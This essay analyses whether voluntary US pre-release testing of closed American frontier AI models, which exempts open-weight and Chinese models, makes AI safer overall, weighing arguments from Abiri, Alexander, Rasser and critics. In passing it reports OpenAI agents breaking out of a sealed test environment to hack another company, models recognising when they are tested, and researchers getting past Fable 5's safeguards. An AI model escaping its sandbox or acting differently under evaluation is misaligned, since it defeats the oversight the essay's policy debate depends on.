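# Does Regulating Only American Frontier AI Developers Make AI Safer Overall?

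## What American oversight covers and what it leaves out

In the summer of 2026, the United States government set up a voluntary procedure for testing the most capable new AI models before public release. At a closed White House meeting on 4 August, officials told leading American AI companies that the procedure would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. The exemption covers the Chinese models that compete most closely with American ones. Bloomberg reported the decision, citing unnamed sources, in an article that The Straits Times published as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

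The procedure covers American frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their customers can also use Chinese models, as can criminals and foreign intelligence services. Whether testing only American models makes AI safer overall therefore depends on more than the quality of the tests.

### Closed and open-weight models

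A trained AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called weights. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes them in *Toward a Federal Framework* as parameters that scale the signals passing between the units of a neural network, and so determine how an input turns into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

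The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or those of licensed hosts. Customers send requests and get answers, as with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The developer can watch how people use the model, refuse some requests, ban an account or withdraw the model. The model's safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks) stay in place because users have no access to the weights.

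The developer of an open-weight model publishes its numerical weights, which others can download and customise, as Mitchell (2026) writes in *SCOOP*. Customising can include training the model not to refuse requests. The developer also cannot monitor a user who runs the model on private hardware, and it cannot recall the copies. The best-known Chinese models are open-weight: Kimi K3 from the start-up Moonshot, Alibaba's Qwen series, and DeepSeek's models. Some American models are too. Mitchell describes Nvidia as a top American developer of open-weight models, and OpenAI offers some alongside its closed products.

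Pre-release review is government testing of a model for dangerous capabilities before the public can use it. If testers miss something in a closed model, the developer can add a filter the following week, but once an open-weight model is published, no one can keep its weights from spreading. The American government began with closed models, though on technical grounds alone one might have expected it to begin with open-weight ones.

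### The executive order of 2 June

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, had already been receiving models from OpenAI and Anthropic for testing since 2024. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in the spring of 2026 to submit theirs as well. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations with a staff of fewer than 200. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do without them. The companies could leave the arrangement at any time, and CAISI had no power to block a release.

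The White House went further because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic announced the model in April and restricted access to it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House postponed a planned order on advanced AI in late May, and that President Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

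Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending government networks and critical infrastructure against hacking. The review comes from its third section, which gave several agencies 60 days to build the following procedure.

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process that measures how good a model is at cyber operations, and they set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, decides after consulting other officials which models count as "covered frontier models".
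2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development falls into that class.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under agreed terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. Developer and government together choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

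The 30-day period in the order ends when the developer plans to release the model to the other trusted partners. Press accounts usually describe it as the 30 days before release, but the public may get the model later than those partners do. The order makes 30 days the maximum and sets no minimum.

Every step depends on the developer's consent, and the section's closing clause rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The government does have stronger powers elsewhere, and on 12 June it used an export-control directive to cut off foreigners' access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. The benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so under the order's wording, a model that was unremarkable at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen would not become a covered model.

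The order refers throughout to "AI developers" and does not distinguish between them by nationality or by whether their models are closed or open-weight. Under that wording, Moonshot could have asked for a review, and so could Nvidia for an open-weight model, but the scope was narrowed two months later.

### The framework of August

A White House official said the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The staff-level meeting with industry followed on 4 August. The White House has not published the framework, so what the public knows about it comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

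Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites several such people as saying that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Perhaps the classified threshold defines both, and "state-of-the-art" means whatever the NSA's benchmark picks out. Outsiders cannot tell, and apparently some of the companies briefed could not either.

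Under the review process Axios described, submitted models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who opens them. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge. Developers should send versions as close to public release as possible, so earlier versions would largely escape review. During the review, the company's own employees would have limited access to the model. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, highlights this limit on employee access because earlier governance proposals often neglected companies' own use of their unreleased models.

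The framework excludes open models and reportedly states explicitly that nothing in it restricts them after release. Officials at the meeting said they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's sources. For now, companies that work with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. They also disagree about whether the exemption helps them. It spares them a hurdle while they try to catch up with the leaders, but Nolan found that some feared customers would come to prefer closed models with implied government approval.

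The administration's reasons for drawing the line where it did are unclear. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a security conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent defender of open models, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the briefing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that officials seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed American companies more than Chinese competition. All of this is consistent with a government that was thinking about its own open-weight industry at least as much as about China's.

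### What is secret, and what is merely unpublished

The June order expressly classifies only the benchmarking process, though Axios reads it as also classifying the coverage threshold. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House chose to withhold it. An official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them." Some press accounts have confused this point. Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense*, for instance, says the order classified the framework.

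There is a reasonable argument for keeping the benchmark secret, since a developer who knew the test could train a model to look weak on it. That argument hardly justifies keeping the rules of the procedure secret. People in industry told Semafor they worried that companies left out of the briefing might decline to take part because they knew too little about the framework. In September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish it, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

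Secrecy also limits what anyone can conclude about safety. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that the public cannot examine the framework or the results of the evaluations. Judging whether one-sided review lowers total risk requires some idea of how much it reduces the danger from the models it covers. Outsiders have to estimate that from the public record of earlier testing.

### Why Chinese developers fall outside

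The American tests reportedly cover closed models and exempt open ones. The exemption of Chinese models made headlines in August, but an open-weight model from Nvidia or OpenAI is as exempt as one from Moonshot. Someone who switches from a reviewed model to an unreviewed one may well end up with an American product. "Outside model" is therefore a more useful term than "Chinese model" for any model that the American review does not cover.

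Chinese developers would remain outside the framework even if the White House dropped the exemption. The framework rewards companies that want good relations with the US government, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that." Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He described it as a mechanism for cooperation before release, and said restrictions on the use of Chinese models were part of a separate fight over access and procurement.

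The published accounts differ on whether the rules could cover a Chinese company's closed, state-of-the-art model. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Gizmodo, reported that the rules apply only to American developers of proprietary models. The definition that Axios obtained does not mention nationality, so the Chinese model would fit it and the company could in principle submit it. The discrepancy hardly matters in practice, because it is hard to imagine a Chinese company handing its best unreleased model to a process in which the NSA decides what counts.

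### State laws that go by size

Three states have passed binding laws on frontier AI that differ in scope. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025. Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. CSIS compared these laws with other American bills and European rules and found common requirements. Developers must adopt and publish a safety framework (possibly with redactions), assess their models for dangerous capabilities, and take measures against catastrophic outcomes. The threshold for a catastrophe is high, at more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, depending on the law.

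Illinois requires developers to use third-party evaluators, while California and New York only require them to disclose whether they used any. All three states require developers to write safety plans, publish them and act on them, but these shared requirements don't include government testing before release.

American bills of this type cover developers based on the computing power used to train a model, usually combined with a test of computing cost or company revenue. SB 53 as enacted sets the computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its fuller duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A Chinese company that exceeded these thresholds would meet the definition just as an American one would. Alibaba's revenue is many times the required amount, but a start-up such as Moonshot's might not be high enough, and outsiders often have to estimate how much computing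 power a Chinese developer used. The four differences of scope that CSIS identifies do not include the publication of weights, so an American company that avoids the federal review by publishing its weights may still be subject to state rules.

SB 53 and RAISE may cover a large Chinese developer on paper, but in practice they mainly constrain companies that do business in the United States. A state attorney general can put pressure on a company that has offices, contracts or paying customers in the state. The attorney general has much less leverage over a company that posts its weights online from Beijing and has no revenue in the state, and how far a state could pursue such a company is an open legal question. According to CSIS, both laws also place duties only on developers, so an American cloud company that downloads a Chinese model and rents it out does not take on the developer's obligations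 merely by hosting it.

A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House has asked Congress for a light national standard that would override them.

### The accord of 29 September

Over the summer, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a further voluntary agreement, the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which uses the administration's new name for AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the signatories as [Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX], all American.

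Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits. The companies promise to monitor their models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to keep the models from gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an external auditor also examines them, and a board committee reviews compliance.

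The accord applies only to companies that sign it, and Chinese developers did not. It is voluntary, but it covers a signatory's whole company, and Crowell & Moring's summary contains no exemption for open-weight models. The accord's internal controls may therefore apply to Nvidia's open-weight models, which the August framework does not cover. Those controls also begin during training, well before the government would see a near-final version of a model.

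Much of the accord was still a plan in early December. At a meeting on 3 December, the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim for a board committee to hold the first compliance review by the same date.

### The position in early December 2026

News coverage through early December reports no change to the August framework or its exemption. Changes may come from the "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials that Trump created in October and gave 120 days to report to him. Its charter includes standards for advanced models and the question of whether laboratories should have to notify the government of security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

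Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill to put oversight of frontier AI under civilian control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which makes binding rules more likely, though the president can still veto them. The only new federal measure that month aimed directly at Chinese developers came on 16 November, when the Commerce Department moved to stop them from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Such a rule may slow the training of Chinese models, but it doesn't let American testers examine them before release.

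### What "safer overall" means

A policy makes AI safer overall if it lowers the total expected harm from all AI models, wherever their developers are. Expected harm is the probability of each kind of damage multiplied by its size, summed across all kinds and models. It includes crimes committed with released models and accidents with unreleased ones, and harm counts equally in every country.

By this definition, the review could improve every model it covers and still fail if it caused enough dangerous use to move to models it doesn't cover. It could also succeed without changing any Chinese models if it reduced danger at home by more than it increased danger elsewhere.

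There are three main views on regulating only American developers. Some people think American oversight helps even if other countries don't follow, because American companies build the most capable models and much of the danger arises inside their labs. Others think it shifts risk elsewhere, by sending users to models the US government hasn't reviewed and by slowing the developers most open to American influence. A third group wants a model's capabilities to determine whether it is reviewed, regardless of its developer's nationality or whether its weights are public.

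## The case that oversight of American developers helps even on its own

People who support American oversight without waiting for other countries give several different reasons. Together, these make an argument with five premises.

1. New dangerous capabilities usually appear first in American models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, use "emerging risks" for those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and the companies at that frontier are mostly American.
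2. Some harm arises inside the laboratory and cannot move abroad with the customers. OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked another company, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* concludes that "stricter AI guardrails and standards are urgently needed".
3. Other developers take time to catch up, and defenders can use that time to repair weaknesses. The June order is built around this idea, since it gives trusted partners early access to covered models.
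4. Oversight costs American developers little progress. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, say that some policies would reduce risk "without meaningfully impacting innovation".
5. A country that regulates its own developers has more standing to ask others to do the same. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that American seriousness about safety might give pro-safety factions in China more room.

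If all five hold, oversight of American developers lowers total risk even when no other country follows.

The premise about standing has the least support. In an essay on US–China competition, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and can shape the rules and norms that govern it. But that influence would come from leading in AI, which a country can do without regulating its developers.

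The argument also assumes that testing works. Some evidence suggests that it changes what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also report that reliable testing has become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested.

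### Abiri on giving up regulation to win a race

The most common reason for opposing American rules is fear of losing to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines that argument on its own terms. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University School of Transnational Law, uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won. He says its supporters think that "every month of additional speed is worth more to national security" than any risk the rules would remove. He sees a narrower form of this thinking in Beijing. He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions are all true.

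Abiri rejects the durable lead assumption, that a burst of unregulated speed can become a lasting advantage, because AI know-how spreads too fast. Falling costs let followers match the leaders with fewer resources, many developers publish their models, and researchers take what they know to new employers and countries. He adds that export controls on chips pushed Chinese companies to use computing power more efficiently. By the figures he cites, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in the 13 months to February 2025. On this argument, a government that drops its rules accepts permanent risks in exchange for a few months' advantage.

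This reply creates a problem for the wider case for oversight. When capabilities spread quickly, racing is less worthwhile, but an American review also gives less warning. If rivals catch up within months, defenders have only those months to repair weaknesses before outside models have the same capabilities.

Abiri disputes the "low drag assumption", which, despite its name, is the belief that oversight slows development a great deal. Its supporters say that compliance takes money from research, that approval takes months, and that talent and investment leave for countries with fewer rules. Abiri answers that well-designed rules can speed up development because companies know what to expect. He cites a British scheme that lets financial firms test new products under supervision and has cut the time to authorisation by 40%. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new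 drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law and restrictive immigration policy.

The British and American examples compare a slow regulator with a faster one. Neither shows what happens without a regulator, so they are better evidence that the design of regulation matters than that oversight has no drawbacks. One of Abiri's own examples shows a rule causing delay. He says Baidu held its chatbot back for about six months while Chinese officials completed a security assessment, though he uses the example to show that Chinese developers face rules too. He also concedes that bad rules do damage, and mentions estimates that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, cost banks over $50 billion a year and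 burdened small banks most. He concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do.

The net security benefit assumption is that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hurried deployment takes away. Abiri tests it over three periods, which he borrows from Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Over about a year, the main dangers are disinformation and cyberattacks. He finds three remedies for disinformation in the literature, all of which depend on regulation: labels showing where a video or image came from, disclosure of how platforms rank content, and legal liability. Over one to three years, he worries that models will help people make biological weapons. Screening models before release and recalling dangerous ones require an authority that can compel developers to comply.

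Beyond three years he considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed human abilities in strategically important fields. Here he thinks the case for racing is at its strongest, and he answers three versions of it:

- Democracies should build AGI first so that it carries their values. Abiri replies that rivals can steal or copy the weights, so the first country to build it may quickly lose control of it.
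- Safety researchers need access to the most advanced models. Abiri replies that they already have access and still lack a theory of how to make a model's goals match its developers' intentions. Research can also continue under controls, as work on recombinant DNA did after scientists agreed on precautions at Asilomar in 1975.
- Early movers gain advantages that compound, while everyone benefits from their safety discoveries. Abiri points to weapons technologies in which early rules, he says, gave lasting advantages to countries that complied.

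Abiri's main example for the last reply is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also binds rivals, so it is better evidence for international agreements than for one country regulating alone. He says that scholars consider unilateral approaches "likely to prove inadequate in the face of inherently transnational risks", and he counts uncontrolled open-weight models among the gaps. If his article succeeds, it shows that abandoning safety rules is a poor way to gain security, but not that American rules lower total risk on their own.

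### Alexander's estimate of the cost

Alexander also accepts the idea of a race for the sake of argument. He had questioned it in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, pointing out that nobody who "won" at electricity came to rule the world. He was writing in 2025, before the federal review existed, about California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal equivalent. These would require developers to have safety plans, test for dangerous capabilities, protect whistleblowers and tell the government about dangerous test results. He calculates the effect on the race as follows.

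1. Two non-profits that run similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, have annual budgets that he estimates at $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work.
2. He expects training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing adds about a thousandth at most.
3. People he asked at AI laboratories said most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay. They suggested a total of about 1% of training costs.
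4. He adds perhaps another 1% for the demands he expects next, which are outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.
5. He credits the United States with ten times China's computing power, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. If each training run costs 2% more, the same budget buys about 2% less, and the ratio falls from 10 to about 9.8.

Alexander thinks chip exports matter far more than safety rules to the American lead over China. By one projection he cites, selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in newly added computing power to about two to one. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, likewise called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States can control. Alexander even doubts that safety rules slow America down relative to China. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect their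 model weights, and better protection keeps out Chinese spies. Tracking chips would make smuggling harder, and modest rules now might prevent a disaster that would lead a panicked government to impose much harsher ones.

The 1% is the weakest number in the calculation, because it comes from informal conversations with unnamed people. Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that verifying chip locations would require redesigning how companies sell chips and run data centres. Another reader pointed out that some safety advocates want to cap the computing power used in a training run, and that a cap holds a country back more as it acquires more chips. Alexander allows that his estimate may be off by a factor of ten and that there may be ten such measures. Ten measures at 10% each would double the cost of training and halve the American advantage. He answers that export controls would still matter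 more, which may be true, but the effect of the rules would still be large.

Measuring the burden in computing power also obscures the losses from delay. The federal review can take up to 30 days, and a company may lose more from a late release than it spends on the tests. The record so far is mildly encouraging. Clark (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a House committee that the company had released some of the world's most capable models while taking part in government testing. That testing was voluntary, and Anthropic kept full control over when to release, so its experience is weaker evidence about the effects of a binding review.

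Alexander would change his mind if the rules were strict enough to slow American AI substantially and arrived once China had solved its chip shortage, which he expects it to do in the 2030s. He already objects to rules on organisations that use AI, such as a 2024 Colorado law requiring yearly checks for discrimination. China hopes to win by using AI in factories, schools and drones, so he thinks rules that discourage American organisations from using it do more harm than rules on a few rich developers.

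### Rasser's case for a review agency

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington organisation, describes what happens when the government has no settled procedure. His example is the June directive that barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. The directive followed within about a day and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch both models off for everyone, and the public could not use Fable 5 again for 18 days. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The Brennan Center adds that the directive came before the testing process in the June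 order could have started.

Rasser wants Congress to create an independent agency to evaluate models and to pass a separate law authorising the government to act on its findings. He argues that without the law, officials would again resort to export controls, and that without a credible evaluator, they would issue orders without sound evidence. The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. The review would be mandatory, unlike the present procedure.

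For an urgent threat, it would have 72 hours to check a specific claim against the results of its earlier review. It could then impose a temporary order, but would have to justify it in writing within 30 days or let it lapse. The response would depend on the finding:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Narrower access and more logging |
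| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions and required repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and classified review |

CAISI would supply the technical staff, but it is small. Rasser says it has roughly 30 people and about $30 million in total funding since 2024, and he cites proposals for $84 million to $100 million a year. To keep companies and politicians from controlling the agency, he proposes fixed terms for its leaders, unclassified findings, limits on moving between the agency and industry, and public funding instead of industry fees.

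Rasser thinks a scheduled review would do less commercial damage than sudden shutdowns. Companies could plan for it, and most of it would run alongside testing they already do. A certificate might also help them sell abroad, as a federal security standard for cloud services helped providers sell to government agencies. Allied governments could eventually recognise the reviews as their own, which would lend some support to the hope that regulation at home earns influence abroad. He admits that many allies are now hedging against dependence on America because its export decisions seem unpredictable.

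Rasser compares the agency with the June restrictions, which are easy to improve on. An opponent of review would compare it with a government that leaves developers alone. Rasser doubts that this is a realistic alternative, since an administration opposed to AI regulation ordered the June restrictions ten days after setting up a voluntary process. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, also expect future risks to be harder to handle case by case. Rasser shares the fear that interruptions drive customers to cheaper Chinese models, so he emphasizes predictability. He would apply the same process to any developer whose model raised comparable concerns, but he doesn't explain how the agency would get a Chinese company to comply.

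### Why partial coverage can still lower risk

American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of Alexander's readers argued that "heavy" rules, such as an order to stop advancing the frontier, make little sense without an international agreement, while "light" rules, such as testing, can be worth having even if nobody else adopts them. The case for acting alone mostly supports light rules.

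Light rules on American developers lower total risk if they prevent more harm than they push elsewhere. The case is easiest to make for accidents inside laboratories. If oversight prevents one at OpenAI, the world is safer, whatever a Chinese developer like Moonshot does. The case is harder to make for misuse, because an attacker can pick whichever capable model refuses least. Once a downloadable model is as capable as the reviewed ones, it can undo much of the benefit of their safeguards. Until then, an attacker who avoids the reviewed models has to use a weaker one.

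Repairs made before other models catch up also protect against models outside American oversight. If an American model finds a hole in hospital software and the vendor closes it, a Chinese model that has the same skill six months later cannot use that hole. This is probably the best reason to think that reviewing only some models can reduce the danger from all of them. The argument is strongest for software, where a patch may take days or weeks, although many organisations are slow to install one. Defences against a new pathogen take much longer to build.

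More speculatively, American restraint may slow foreign developers directly, since they may depend on what American companies release, for instance by training their models on the outputs of American ones. The Substack essay *America First* suggests that, if this dependence is strong, action by the United States alone might work nearly as well as a global agreement and much faster. American companies could meanwhile continue to make progress internally. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation and calls for measurements of how much of each foreign release derives from American models.

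The argument could hold even if some of its premises were false. If domestic regulation gave the United States no influence abroad, the other benefits would remain. If foreign models gained dangerous capabilities as early as American ones, testing would do little to prevent misuse but could still prevent accidents in American laboratories.

This case depends on oversight slowing American developers only slightly. If it slowed them a lot, new capabilities would start to appear first in other countries, and defenders would lose their early warning. A larger share of laboratory accidents would also happen where American officials have no access. Alexander thinks the American lead is long enough to absorb a small delay, whereas Abiri thinks any lead lasts only months. A one-month delay would use up a small part of a two-year lead but a third of a three-month lead.

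## The case that it moves risk abroad or makes it worse

Critics of American-only oversight make four claims, and they often run them together:

- Customers leave supervised models for unsupervised ones.
- Malicious users leave first, so the rule binds mainly harmless people.
- Defenders lose the best tools while attackers keep comparable ones.
- American developers slow down, and less careful ones set the pace.

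Many of the critics spoke up in June and July 2026, after the export-control directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They were criticizing a shutdown, which disrupts customers far more than a pre-release test like the August review. Evidence about the directive therefore applies only partly to the review.

### A rule that does nothing and a rule that does harm

Suppose a rule makes an American model refuse to help a thief break into a bank's network, so he downloads a Chinese model that helps him just as well. The bank is in the same danger as it would have been without the rule, and money has been spent on testing. The rule could increase the danger if the American developer would otherwise have spotted the thief and closed his account, or if the bank's security staff lost a tool they needed.

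To show that a rule is ineffective, a critic can compare models. If outside models can do the same dangerous things at about the same time, restricting the American ones achieves little. A claim of harm is stronger and needs evidence about what people did in response to the rule. The critic has to show that:

1. use moved because of the rule, and not for some other reason;
2. it moved to something more dangerous;
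3. the added harm exceeds the harm that the rule prevented.

The remedies also differ. An ineffective rule wastes money and attention but might work if it covered more models, while a harmful rule is worth repealing even if it costs nothing to run.

Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Cairncross as saying, in one sentence, that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation" and be obsolete within 48 hours. If the rules were obsolete, they would be ineffective, which is a separate claim from saying they would do damage. The damage he described falls on American companies, and showing that it makes anyone less safe requires a further argument.

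Much of the criticism in June was of the weaker kind. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) assumes that open models are less than a year behind, so a ban can only briefly delay the problem, though the delay might be useful if people used the time. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control "only works on something that lives in one place". It cites British tests in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. This comparison is a fair objection to singling out one company, but it doesn't show that risk moves beyond American oversight, because GPT-5.5 is also a closed American model.

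### Customers leave for unsupervised models

In an August letter to the administration, five Democratic senators warned that without consistent policy, customers "would be incentivized to migrate to models from foreign vendors", including Chinese ones (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). They wanted the administration to state its standards, its legal authority and how a company could challenge a decision. They did not object to oversight itself.

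Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) explain how the shift might happen in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, published on the national-security site Lawfare. They argue that when access can vanish overnight, foreign governments and businesses learn that "depending on American AI is itself a risk". They point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and advertised it as free of borders. A Japanese laboratory, Sakana, promised frontier capability without the risk of export controls. These rivals clearly saw a selling point, but Z.ai must have trained its model before the directive, and an advertisement doesn't show that any customer switched.

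OpenAI had made a different version of the argument a year earlier. Responding to a White House request for advice, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, listed the "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states" as one of China's advantages. Regulatory arbitrage usually means moving business to wherever the rules are lightest. Lehane argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, and so burden only one side. He counted 781 state bills and asked for federal relief from them. He also proposed voluntary federal testing through the Commerce Department, which is close to what the government later built. His warning therefore applies much more to a patchwork of state laws than to the federal review.

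Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, doubts that regulation is the main reason customers leave. He told Gioino that "cost and fine-tunability are the drivers of Chinese AI adoption", although he agreed that erratic policy made the problem worse. Customers who leave over price would have left without the rule.

The effect on risk also depends on which work customers move. Gioino reports that the delivery company DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and send routine analytics to Chinese models. Routine analytics is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on any model. Moving it takes revenue from American developers, but it raises total risk only if the new model causes problems such as exposing the customer's data or introducing security flaws. Lehane offered evidence that outside models are more dangerous, saying that DeepSeek's models were more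 likely to explain how to commit identity fraud. That matters for customers who want to commit fraud, but has little relevance to DoorDash's analytics.

### Malicious users leave first

Safeguards inconvenience criminals more than they do legitimate users, so criminals have more reason to switch to other models. Edgard Capdevielle, head of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who has advised the US government on export controls, wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the controls "do nothing to slow attackers with access to open weight and foreign models".

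If the attackers all switch to equally good models, the rule is ineffective, because they do as much damage as they would have done without it. The rule does harm if switching also hides them from a developer who was watching their accounts. To show that this matters, a critic would need cases in which an American company would probably have caught an attacker who instead went unnoticed on a model the rule doesn't cover.

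There is also some evidence that rule-breakers still prefer American models. Moussouris says that when Fable 5 disappeared, the Chinese developers who had been distilling it (training their own models on its outputs) carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Those laboratories needed the best available model to copy, whereas a criminal may settle for one that is good enough. How many attackers switch to models the rules don't cover probably depends on how much worse those models are at the particular crime.

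### Defenders lose the best tools

Repairing a software flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first, so a safeguard that blocks an attacker's request will often block a defender's too. This is why the June directive angered network security professionals.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the directive, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* quotes them as writing that the directive had "taken the best models away from defenders". AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* describes the harm to volunteers who maintain open-source software. Many of them now rely on AI coding agents because the time between the report of a flaw and its first exploitation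 keeps shrinking, and many of those who do are not American citizens.

The argument could also weaken the case for oversight, which depends on defenders using an American lead to fix weaknesses before other models catch up. Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, says this was the White House's strategy and that the restrictions risked wasting the opportunity. He would accept wider access for defenders even if some malicious users also gained access.

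Moussouris thinks the effects outlasted the directive. When Fable 5 came back, its new safeguards passed some coding and debugging requests to an older, weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that the safeguards flagged harmless requests more often. She expects other American developers to tighten their safeguards in the same way to avoid similar orders. She cites as precedent the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so web browsers shipped with weak encryption that attackers exploited. If she is right about the history, that security rule clearly reduced security.

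However, if attackers have comparable tools, losing access to the American ones should hurt defenders less. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports the signatories' argument that the problem Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 exists across other leading models. Defenders can use those models too, as the AI company Hugging Face did in July when it turned to a Chinese one.

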